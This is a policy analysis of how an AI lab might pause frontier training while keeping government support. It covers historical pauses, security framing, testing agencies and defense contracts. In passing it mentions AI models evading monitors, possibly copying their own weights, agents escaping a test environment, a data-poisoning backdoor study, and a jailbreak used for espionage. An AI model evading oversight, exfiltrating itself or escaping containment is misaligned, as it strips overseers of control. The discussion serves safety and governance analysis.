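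The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this type of work for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it.

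The pause lasted just over a year. In March 2012 the board looked at revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within months, but the researchers continued the pause while governments worked out rules. They declared it over on January 23, 2013, except in countries that hadn't finished their rules. Scientists working in the United States or with American funding had to wait until the health department issued its funding rules in February.

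NIH didn't punish the two teams for stopping or move their work to competitors. The new rules required a special review before the department would fund more experiments of this kind. The government caused a larger interruption in October 2014, when it responded to accidents at federal laboratories by suspending funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The suspension lasted until December 2017.

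The case is encouraging evidence that it helps to inform officials before a pause. They already knew about the danger from a panel they had chosen, so they had little reason to see the pause as a failure of nerve. The case is weaker evidence about how officials would react to a pause if they were worried about competition. An AI lab that stops alone would have none of the advantages of the bird flu pause, in which the field's leading researchers stopped together, only a narrow set of experiments was covered, and NIH didn't think it was racing another country to make the virus more contagious.

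It also shows that a pause can last longer than planned once governments become involved. The researchers had offered 60 days, but when they tied the end of the pause to official rules, they gave control of the timetable to people with less reason to hurry.

### What a lab risks by relying on testers

If a lab waits for a government evaluation before it stops, it keeps running a model it believes to be dangerous. When a halt is urgent, testing should come after it, as should briefings. The lab can present the first few weeks of the pause as time to check the evidence, which also gives officials a decision to wait for.

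Testing requires someone to run the model. OpenAI's September halt covered all use of its most capable models, so outside testers couldn't have examined them without an exception. Testing can also cause harm, as Mythos 5 did during the test that revealed its behavior. UK AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default, and a paused lab should insist on at least that much isolation. An exception for testing on isolated machines would let testers keep gathering evidence without the lab resuming the paused work.

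Political pressure on the testers is harder for a lab to manage. In June, officials told CAISI to keep testing internally but pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its public work had exposed security flaws in Chinese models and helped American companies avoid them. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a month later, but AP was still reporting in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

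By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

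Both could be right. A warning from CAISI would now reach decision-makers sooner than before. If the White House wants reassuring results, a warning would also be especially convincing, because the testers would have had a reason not to give it. But a finding of no danger would be less convincing than when CAISI was further from the White House. Members of Congress and judges, who may have to decide whether officials treated a lab fairly, could reasonably doubt either result.

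Secrecy limits the audience further. Classified findings may persuade an NSA director and the president's staff, but the lab can't quote them to customers, investors or a court. If officials later accuse the lab of weakening the country, it may be unable to say that the government's own experts agreed with it. Budd notes that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers, so a lab might not see the full evaluation of its own model. Before handing anything over, the lab should ask for a short unclassified statement of what the testers examined and whether they confirmed its main finding. It can also give the same model to UK AISI, with fewer restrictions on what the institute may publish.

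If a tester supports one pause, the lab could find it harder to pause without a tester's support the next time. Officials would ask why CAISI hadn't confirmed the danger, and the lab's own executives, under commercial pressure, might ask the same. Testers would then have an informal veto over a decision that depends partly on evidence they can't yet gather. A lab can prevent this by stating in its safety policy, before any dispute arises, that a tester's warning is enough to trigger a pause but isn't required. The policy should also list the internal findings that would be enough on their own, such as a model evading its monitors during training, so that a pause without outside confirmation doesn't look improvised.

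## Does it help to present the halt as protection against adversaries?

Presenting the halt as protection against adversaries probably helps a lab that delays training for a few weeks to finish a specific security upgrade. It would help much less with a long pause, because officials who fear an adversary usually want the country to move faster, and because most security work can go on while a model trains. A lab that calls its halt a matter of national security also gives officials grounds for measures the lab didn't ask for.

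An adversary could steal a model's weights, copy the model by training another one on its answers, or tamper with it. Labs have some evidence for each danger, but a halt is a good defense against only part of the threat.

### Stealing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or permission. No lab appears to have reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. In a 2024 report, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to attack model weights. They thought labs couldn't yet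 withstand the most capable state hackers and would probably need help from security agencies to do so.

Delaying training adds to the protection from better security because thieves can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet. This matters because weights are hard to protect during training. Thousands of chips hold pieces of the model, the system saves copies at intervals, and many engineers need access to fix faults. Rebuilding security in the middle of a run is much harder than finishing the work before it starts.

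But a halt does not protect the weights a lab already has, which sit on the servers it uses to answer customers' questions. Theft also stops being a reason to halt once the lab has secured the computers it will use for the next model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can acquire some of a better model's abilities without access to its weights by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The evidence for this danger is stronger than for theft. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agencies accused six companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*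 (2026). A month earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) had covered a claim that some of the copied ability ends up in Chinese military systems.

Labs can do a good deal to prevent copying without halting development. They can block accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and they can hide a model's reasoning, which is especially useful to copiers. Neither defense is complete. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October the security company Xint described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another,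 which could have made copying cheaper.

A halt in training hardly affects distillation, because copiers work from a model that is in service. If a lab stops training but keeps serving customers, its best model is just as exposed as before, and copiers have longer to catch up with it. A release hold would work better, since it keeps the strongest model's answers away from rivals. If a lab blamed distillation for a training halt, analysts at the NSA, which helped write the September warning, could easily recognize the explanation as a pretext.

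### Sabotage and hijacking

An adversary could tamper with a model by planting harmful material in its training data. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the archive's English-language items from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, grew from 37 to about 40,000. The auditors also got one of Meta's Llama models to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. A developer can't fix this by blocking the website afterwards, because the material has already shaped the model's weights.

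Sabotaging a model may take only a small number of planted documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 were enough to give models of various sizes a hidden trigger. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

If a lab suspects that someone has tampered with a training run, it has a good reason to halt. Continuing would build the flaw further into the model, and staff need time to find out what changed and whether an earlier copy is clean. Better security would protect only later runs. But the lab needs signs of actual tampering. Sabotage is always possible, so the possibility alone is no reason to stop now and restart in two months.

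Halting training would not stop adversaries from hijacking a model that is already in service. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Claude into carrying out much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic responded by banning their accounts and improving its detection.

### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei's reasons for the November delay were to protect the next model's weights and to improve alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, a lead that a single theft could wipe out.

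The security reason is believable, partly because Amodei worried about theft long before he needed to explain a delay. In a March 2025 talk, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said models that could help an unskilled person make biological weapons would need protection so that they "won't be stolen". He expected Anthropic to reach that point within the year.

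Journalists then chose which reason to put first. Ortutay's headline attributed the delay to "safety concerns", while Johnson's said it was meant "to address security". Earlier reports on Anthropic's October prospectus, which apparently described the same delay, mentioned only the theft of weights. An official could easily have seen just one of these explanations, so a lab that wants officials to hear about security has to tell them directly.

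### Who decides what to do about a threat?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how issues become security issues, a process they called securitization. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and calls for urgent measures beyond normal politics. The issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts this, but the threat doesn't have to be real.

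In a pause, the lab is the speaker and officials are the audience. The lab wants only patience while it works on its defenses. But once officials agree that China threatens the country's most valuable technology, they decide what the emergency requires. They might vet the lab's employees, bar foreigners from its offices, move training to a military site or pay for a crash program. The Commerce Department already stopped foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two models in June 2026.

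Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts from officials, experts and the press. They distinguish the language of threat, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional action, from the language of risk, which describes conditions that could cause harm and calls for precautions. They found the language of risk in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where about 20 percent of the passages they labeled concerned regulation and under 2 percent concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, about 3 percent concerned regulation and about 11 percent concerned militarization. Two parts of the same government can therefore describe the same technology very differently, though these counts don't show that the language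 caused any policy.

Warning officials about adversaries can lead them to respond in ways that a pausing lab would strongly oppose. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing human-level AI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. More recently, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), Trump answered industry leaders' calls to slow down by announcing a new agency called AI Force.

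The language of risk is safer for the lab. It could say that the computers for its next model lack certain protections, that installing them will take about eight weeks, and that training will start when outside experts have checked the work. Airlines give much the same kind of explanation when they ground planes to replace a faulty part, and nobody concludes that the government should take them over. But this may not get much attention in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article criticizes this habit.

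Security arguments can also have benefits beyond their original purpose. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of protecting model weights. A government might demand this only to keep models from China, but it would also keep them from criminals and terrorists.

### How physicists kept fission secret

Physicists had to decide what to do about an adversary in early 1939, soon after they learned that uranium atoms split when hit by neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York after fleeing Nazi Germany, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and possibly a bomb. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work in Paris, and raised the idea of not publishing such results.

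Joliot-Curie published anyway. In March he and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium released neutrons, and in April they estimated about 3.5 per split (it is closer to 2.5). He had refused another request to wait, partly because some of the news was already out. His refusal ended the agreement, and Szilard and other physicists in New York published the papers they had been holding back. Within days of the April article, two groups of German scientists alerted their government to what uranium might do.

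Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In June 1940 two Americans published their discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organized a system in which journal editors sent sensitive papers to a committee and authors agreed to delay publication. Scientists complied even though the system was voluntary. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite in 1941, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

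The silence also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American bomb project. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the air force, looked through American journals for reactions to his own discovery about fission. He found none, and the field's leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Soviet spies had already obtained British findings, so his letter was only one of the reasons the program started.

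American physicists had stopped publishing, but their research kept growing. Szilard helped write the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt about German interest in uranium and urged support for American work. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Fear of Germany had led Szilard to make two consistent requests, for secrecy in February and for faster research in August.

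If an AI lab cites adversaries, officials will therefore probably accept the case for secrecy much more readily than the case for stopping. The closest modern equivalents to what Szilard asked for are holding back releases and tightening security, neither of which slows research.

Foreign intelligence services could also reason as Flerov did and take an unexplained halt as a sign that a lab has found something important. An explanation that mentions weak security is worse in one respect, because a thief who learns that a lab's defenses aren't good enough for its next model may wonder how well they protect the current one. The lab can say publicly that it is strengthening security and tell only officials what is missing.

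### Is the fear of China an argument for speed?

Many officials think competition with adversaries is a reason to move faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers cite the race with China to argue against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". A lab that cites China to justify a halt is using the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion.

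The lab can reply that speed is worth little if an adversary can steal the result. The strength of this reply depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, the middle of Amodei's range, and a theft would erase that lead. Suppose also that a security upgrade cuts the chance of theft to 5 percent, and that each month of delay shortens the lead by a month.

If p is the chance of theft without the upgrade, the expected lead without a delay is 9 × (1 − p) months. With a delay of d months it is (9 − d) × 0.95. The delay is worthwhile when the second number is larger:

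| Length of delay | Expected lead after the upgrade | Delay is worthwhile if the chance of theft would otherwise exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 7.1 months | 21% |
| 3 months | 5.7 months | 37% |
| 6 months | 2.9 months | 68% |

Officials who take Chinese espionage seriously could easily accept a figure of 21 percent for a model this valuable, but few would accept 68 percent. So the reply supports a delay like Anthropic's fairly well, but supports a six-month halt poorly.

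The inputs are invented, and two of the assumptions are too simple. A theft wouldn't erase the whole lead, because the thief would still need enough advanced chips to run the model widely and train its successor. This weakens the case for delay and is one reason officials might prefer to rely on chip export controls, which Amodei also supports. A month's delay at one lab also shortens the country's lead by less than a month, because other American labs keep working. This strengthens the case for delay, but it also reminds officials that they could turn to those labs instead.

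The lab can use the security argument to discourage officials from turning to a rival. If they respond to its delay by moving work to a company whose weights are easier to steal, they will make the country's lead less secure. This argument works only if the rival's security really is worse, and a lab shouldn't suggest that without evidence. It could instead invite the NSA to inspect every frontier lab by the same standard. If the rival passes, the paused lab will lose the argument, but officials will have useful information about the rival's security.

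Officials may also ask why the lab can't improve its security while it keeps training. It can do much of the security work that way, so it needs to name the part that requires a halt, such as rebuilding the system that will hold the new weights. If it needs only more guards and better passwords, officials will offer to help with those and expect training to continue.

### Do security arguments persuade people?

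Researchers have run several experiments on how to talk about AI policy, but none tested whether officials are more patient with a pause when a lab explains it as protection against adversaries.

The closest test involving officials, reported in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was not about pauses. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent randomly assigned emails about AI to about 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all of them. Some emails emphasized economic and geopolitical matters, such as competition with China, and others emphasized social and ethical ones, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. A story on either theme raised engagement by about 30 percent compared with an email that only described the organization behind it. The two themes did equally well, regardless of party.

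This suggests that a lab doesn't need to mention China to get an official's attention. But the researchers measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar, not whether they changed their minds. State legislators also don't buy AI for the military, and in 2021 hardly any of them had used a chatbot.

An older experiment measured opinions, but only among the public. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told 2,000 Americans that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China, then gave some of them one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of an arms race leading to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all people.

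Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. Among those who read it, agreement that the country should invest more in military AI was 27 percent lower, according to GovAI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The nationalist article changed little, perhaps because all the participants had just read about the race. The Hawking article gave much the same warning as the Musk one but also had little effect, so the speaker or the wording may have mattered more than the argument.

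Other surveys point in different directions:

- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, and it was lowest when the question was about national security testing. The questions also differed in form and in what they proposed, so the wording doesn't necessarily explain the gap.
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.
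- Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting control of chips. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.
- *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI. This is a correlation, but it fits the worry that frightening people about AI makes them want their own side to have it.

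Going by these results, a lab would gain little support from the general public by talking about China, because most people already favor caution. The argument is aimed at conservatives and at officials, whose views researchers know much less about.

The best recent evidence on security professionals is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. When they ranked threats from advanced AI, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Many of them therefore worry about adversaries without favoring speed over safety.

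However, the survey didn't use a random sample, and it had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development. It also didn't compare different ways of justifying a halt. Researchers could do that fairly cheaply by describing the same pause to several groups of officials, giving each group a different reason, and asking what they would do with the lab's contracts.

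### When is the explanation honest?

A lab that says it halted training to protect against adversaries can test that explanation by asking whether it would resume if the NSA approved its security. Protection from adversaries is the real reason if the lab would resume. If it would stay stopped because it doesn't trust the model, the security explanation is at best incomplete.

Amodei's explanation passes this test insofar as he never claimed security was the only reason, but outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that a fake delay would probably prompt an employee to expose it. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's training schedule could answer the question much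 better than either commenter.

A lab might want to disguise a control problem as a security problem, because officials are used to hearing about spies and a company that can't control its own model sounds incompetent. Officials would then try to solve the security problem. They could send security engineers, have the weights locked down in six weeks and expect training to resume. The lab would have to resume against its own judgment or give a new reason for the pause, which nobody would believe by then. In the meantime, agencies using the lab's current models wouldn't know that its researchers had doubts about how such models behave. A company with public shareholders could also face a fraud suit.

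The two concerns overlap, and a lab can honestly say so. A model that evades its monitors might copy its own weights to an outside computer or help an intruder do it. An intruder might also have been able to exploit the weakness that let OpenAI's agents leave their test environment in July. Officials who care mainly about China therefore have good reason to care about failures like these.

A lab can also fairly spend most of an NSA briefing on theft and most of a CAISI briefing on alignment, as long as both agencies receive the full list of reasons. Each reason should have its own condition for resuming. For example, the lab could require that an outside team try and fail to extract the weights, and that the model pass specific tests of its behavior. Then, if the security work finishes first, officials will already know why the lab hasn't restarted.

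## Would continuing defense work on existing models protect a lab's contracts?

Continuing defense work on existing models would probably protect a lab's contracts during a pause of a few weeks. In a longer pause, it would protect contracts for routine office work better than contracts for hacking or intelligence analysis, where officials want the strongest model they can get.

### What can a paused lab keep doing?

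Running a finished model doesn't require training a new one. A lab can shut down its largest training runs and still do several kinds of work for defense customers:

- Hosting. The lab or a partner runs the model on servers that the government has approved. For classified work Anthropic relied on partners such as Palantir, which built Claude into its own software.
- Security fixes. Engineers repair the software around the model and update the filters that detect misuse.
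- Integration. Engineers connect the model to the customer's documents, databases and other programs.
- Limited fine-tuning. The lab gives a finished model a short round of extra training to make it better at the customer's tasks. This changes the model's weights, so it is the hardest of these activities to reconcile with a pause.

Many users may benefit more from better integration than from a new model. The official who told Vincent about working faster with Claude at home said the main reason was that the Pentagon's own platform lacked connections. A paused lab could add many of those connections without training any model, if the Pentagon allowed it.

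Before the pause, the lab should set aside computers and staff for defense customers, so that serving them doesn't compete with the safety work. It should also decide whether an emergency halt would apply to the model the military uses. OpenAI's September halt stopped all use of its most capable models, and a similar halt could cut off an agency that depended on one of them. Keeping an older, well-tested model ready on the same servers would reduce that risk.

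### What do government versions add?

Labs make government versions by adapting their commercial models to official work and secure systems. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models that refuse less often when given classified material and are better at understanding intelligence documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and working in languages and dialects important to national security. The models can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

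The Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on August 31, 2026, for less secret work. Fortune (2026) reports that it runs on GenAI.mil, a platform open to about three million people, and keeps their data within its own environment. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all have clearance there for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff can use ChatGPT Mil for planning, logistics and repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms.

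Preparing these versions takes time. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Military users therefore often have older models than the public does. In June Trump ordered agencies to close this gap, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of his instructions.

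A pausing lab benefits if the military's version is several months behind the lab's best released model, because engineers can spend the pause moving the newer model onto government systems. Users would then see their model improve while the lab was training nothing.

### Must a supplier provide its newest model?

The labs' agreements with the Pentagon aren't fully public, but its main purchasing rules are. Hegseth ordered "AI model parity" in his January 2026 AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that this means suppliers should be able to deploy their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. This "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", according to the strategy as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

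The 30-day delivery period starts when a model goes on sale to the public, so a lab that releases nothing cannot miss the deadline. The rule does not require suppliers to develop new models on any schedule. When a contract comes up for renewal, however, officials can compare the paused lab's model with a rival's newer one.

In June, Trump set broader terms in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies are to end its contracts, including subcontracts. They can make exceptions for up to a year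 where national security requires it.

A training pause seems compatible with these terms as long as service continues. The lab isn't disabling anything, the order to avoid delay applies to agencies, and a single pause isn't a repeated pattern. But the memorandum creates no rights a company could enforce in court, so a lab couldn't hold a hostile official to this reading. Holding back the release of a finished model is harder to defend, because officials who know the model exists have an instruction to obtain it.

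The approval requirement could cause trouble for a lab that pauses because it doubts its control over its models. If its researchers found the same problem in the model already in service, the lab couldn't withdraw or retrain it without approval, even for safety reasons. The lab should agree with the customer beforehand on whom to call, what evidence would justify a change, and which earlier version would take over.

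A lab planning for pauses should also avoid promising a new model by a certain date. It could instead promise to support a named version for a fixed period, such as 18 months, and have the contract state that a delay in developing the next model isn't a breach. Officials would be less certain about future models but could rely more on the one they have.

### How fast does a frozen model lose ground?

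The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then.

If a lab's models stop improving while the frontier keeps moving at that rate, the ground it loses is 14 points multiplied by the length of the pause in years. The last column of this table shows the loss if progress is twice as fast:

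| Length of pause | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 1 year | 14 | 28 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. At the trend rate, a six-week pause would set a lab back by about a third of that 5-point gap, and a six-month pause by more than the whole gap.

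Officials compare a model with its actual competitors, so a lab that pauses while ahead can lose its advantage well before the overall trend catches up. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 168 in mid-November and wouldn't reach Fable 5.2's score until about April 2027, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within about a week.

The faster rate in the table is plausible. The record rose from about 162 on June 9 to 174 on November 9, which is close to 28 points a year. Measuring to a new record exaggerates the rate, and Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". That score is also at the very top of the range projected from the older trend, so the underlying rate may not have changed. Still, a lab that tells officials what they will lose in a pause should give them both figures.

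Officials who worry about China may care more about how a paused lab's model compares with Chinese ones. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the record with 155. Seven months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.2 Pro, the model it offered the Pentagon would probably have been behind a Chinese one by then.

Index points measure performance on benchmarks, though, not military usefulness, and even the top models can disappoint in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

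The Pentagon's choices also suggest that a lab can trail by a few points without losing its place. The Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil at the end of August even though xAI's best model then scored 156, about 6 points below the record. That gap equals more than five months of progress at the trend rate.

### Does continued service make a lab harder to replace?

If a pause changes nothing for the people who use a model, they have little reason to complain to their superiors. The lab can also cite its continued service as evidence that it is dependable when an official fears that a cautious company will cut off the military.

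Each new connection between the model and a customer's software also adds to what a competitor would have to rebuild. Removing Claude took the Pentagon seven months. If replacing a model takes that long and the pause lasts six weeks, the lab will resume training well before a competitor's model is ready to replace its own.

The Pentagon is reducing these obstacles. Forecast International reports that its January strategy calls for systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity" and for documentation that lets others connect new parts without the main contractor's help. A defense official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

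Officials also have plenty of suppliers to choose from, including some beyond the eight companies with agreements for classified networks. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes defense start-ups suddenly receiving calls from generals and investors.

GenAI.mil offers several models side by side, so users can leave a paused lab's model without any official deciding to switch. The lab might keep its contract but lose most of its users. It would then lose revenue wherever payment depends on use, and the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs set a maximum value, not a guaranteed payment.

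On a platform that offers several models, a paused lab's model can stay useful by being the best at one thing. The official whom Nextgov/FCW interviewed about ChatGPT Mil preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and wanted staff to have all the models to choose from. During a pause, a lab could concentrate on a few tasks its model already does well, such as translating a particular language or summarizing maintenance records, because officials have little reason to remove a tool that some of their staff prefer.

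### Which customers would want the next model?

How long a customer stays satisfied with an existing model depends on the work. A logistics office that uses one for travel forms could keep it for a year or more with little loss, because the forms don't get harder when a rival releases a better model.

Hacking and network defense are different because the opponent's tools improve too. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace continues, a model frozen for six months could handle tasks only about 40 percent as long as the newest models could. The agencies that wanted Mythos most were interested in this kind of work, and better support for an older model would hardly satisfy them.

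A lab could therefore lose its most demanding customers during a long pause and keep the others. That would still be serious, because intelligence agencies and military hackers have more influence over national security policy than logistics offices do. The lab could offer the demanding customers help that doesn't involve a stronger model, such as engineers to find and fix flaws with the tools already in service. It could also tell them what evidence would let it end the pause, so that they can judge whether to wait.

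### Is it consistent to sell a technology the lab won't advance?

A lab that calls its next model too dangerous to build while selling its current one to the military can look insincere. Anthropic has already faced a similar complaint. Fudan University points out that the company released Fable 5 five days after publishing a report calling for a coordinated slowdown, and that Sam Altman has described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

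The lab can answer that a tested model already in service differs from a more capable one that nobody has tested. Few people think a drug company is hypocritical if it stops the trial of a new medicine and keeps selling its approved ones. This answer works if the lab paused because of what its next model might be able to do, but not if the model in service has misbehaved.

In that case the lab has to tell its defense customers about the problem and recommend precautions, such as keeping the model away from live networks unless a person is watching. It may not be able to insist on these precautions. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. But a warning about reliability isn't a policy constraint. Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable,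 robust, steerable, and controllable", so the lab would be giving officials information they need to follow their own rules. It should present the warning in those terms and let them decide about the mission.

Employees may also object, as Google's did over Project Maven. People who join a lab because they worry about AI may be especially uncomfortable with military work. A pause could make this worse, because defense work would become a larger share of the lab's activity once research on new models stopped, and managers might ask idle engineers to help with it.

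A lab can reduce employees' resentment by making defense work voluntary and assigning most of the staff freed by the pause to safety. It can't easily offer employees the limits that Google adopted after Project Maven, because the Pentagon now insists that it be allowed to use models for any lawful purpose. Some employees will probably leave, and if they are the ones best able to fix the problem that led to the pause, continuing defense work could make the pause longer.

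### When does fine-tuning become frontier development?

An exception for fine-tuning could defeat the purpose of a pause, because further training can make a finished model much more capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Less than a month later it released R1, which it made by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, and R1 scores 140. The gain of nearly 7 points equals almost six months of progress at the trend rate, and DeepSeek says the extra training needed only about 5 percent as much computing as training V3.

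R1 wasn't an isolated case. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled in 2024, at about the time labs turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

A compute limit is therefore a poor way to separate routine adaptation from new development. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. R1's extra training would fall far below that threshold.

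The lab would do better to limit what fine-tuning can change. It could start only from models it has released, train only on examples from the customer's tasks, and use nothing produced by an unreleased model. It would then compare the tuned model with the original on general benchmarks and on tests of dangerous abilities. If the tuned model did clearly better outside the intended task, the lab would discard it. An outside evaluator should check the results, since critics could otherwise call the exception a loophole.

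Most of what Anthropic described in Claude Gov would probably be allowed under a pause. Teaching a model a dialect or the layout of an intelligence report adds knowledge without making it much more capable in general. Reducing refusals adds no ability either, but it removes a safeguard, so the lab should limit that version to the customers who need it. Training on cybersecurity data is the most doubtful case, because a model that gets better at interpreting an attack may also get better at carrying one out.

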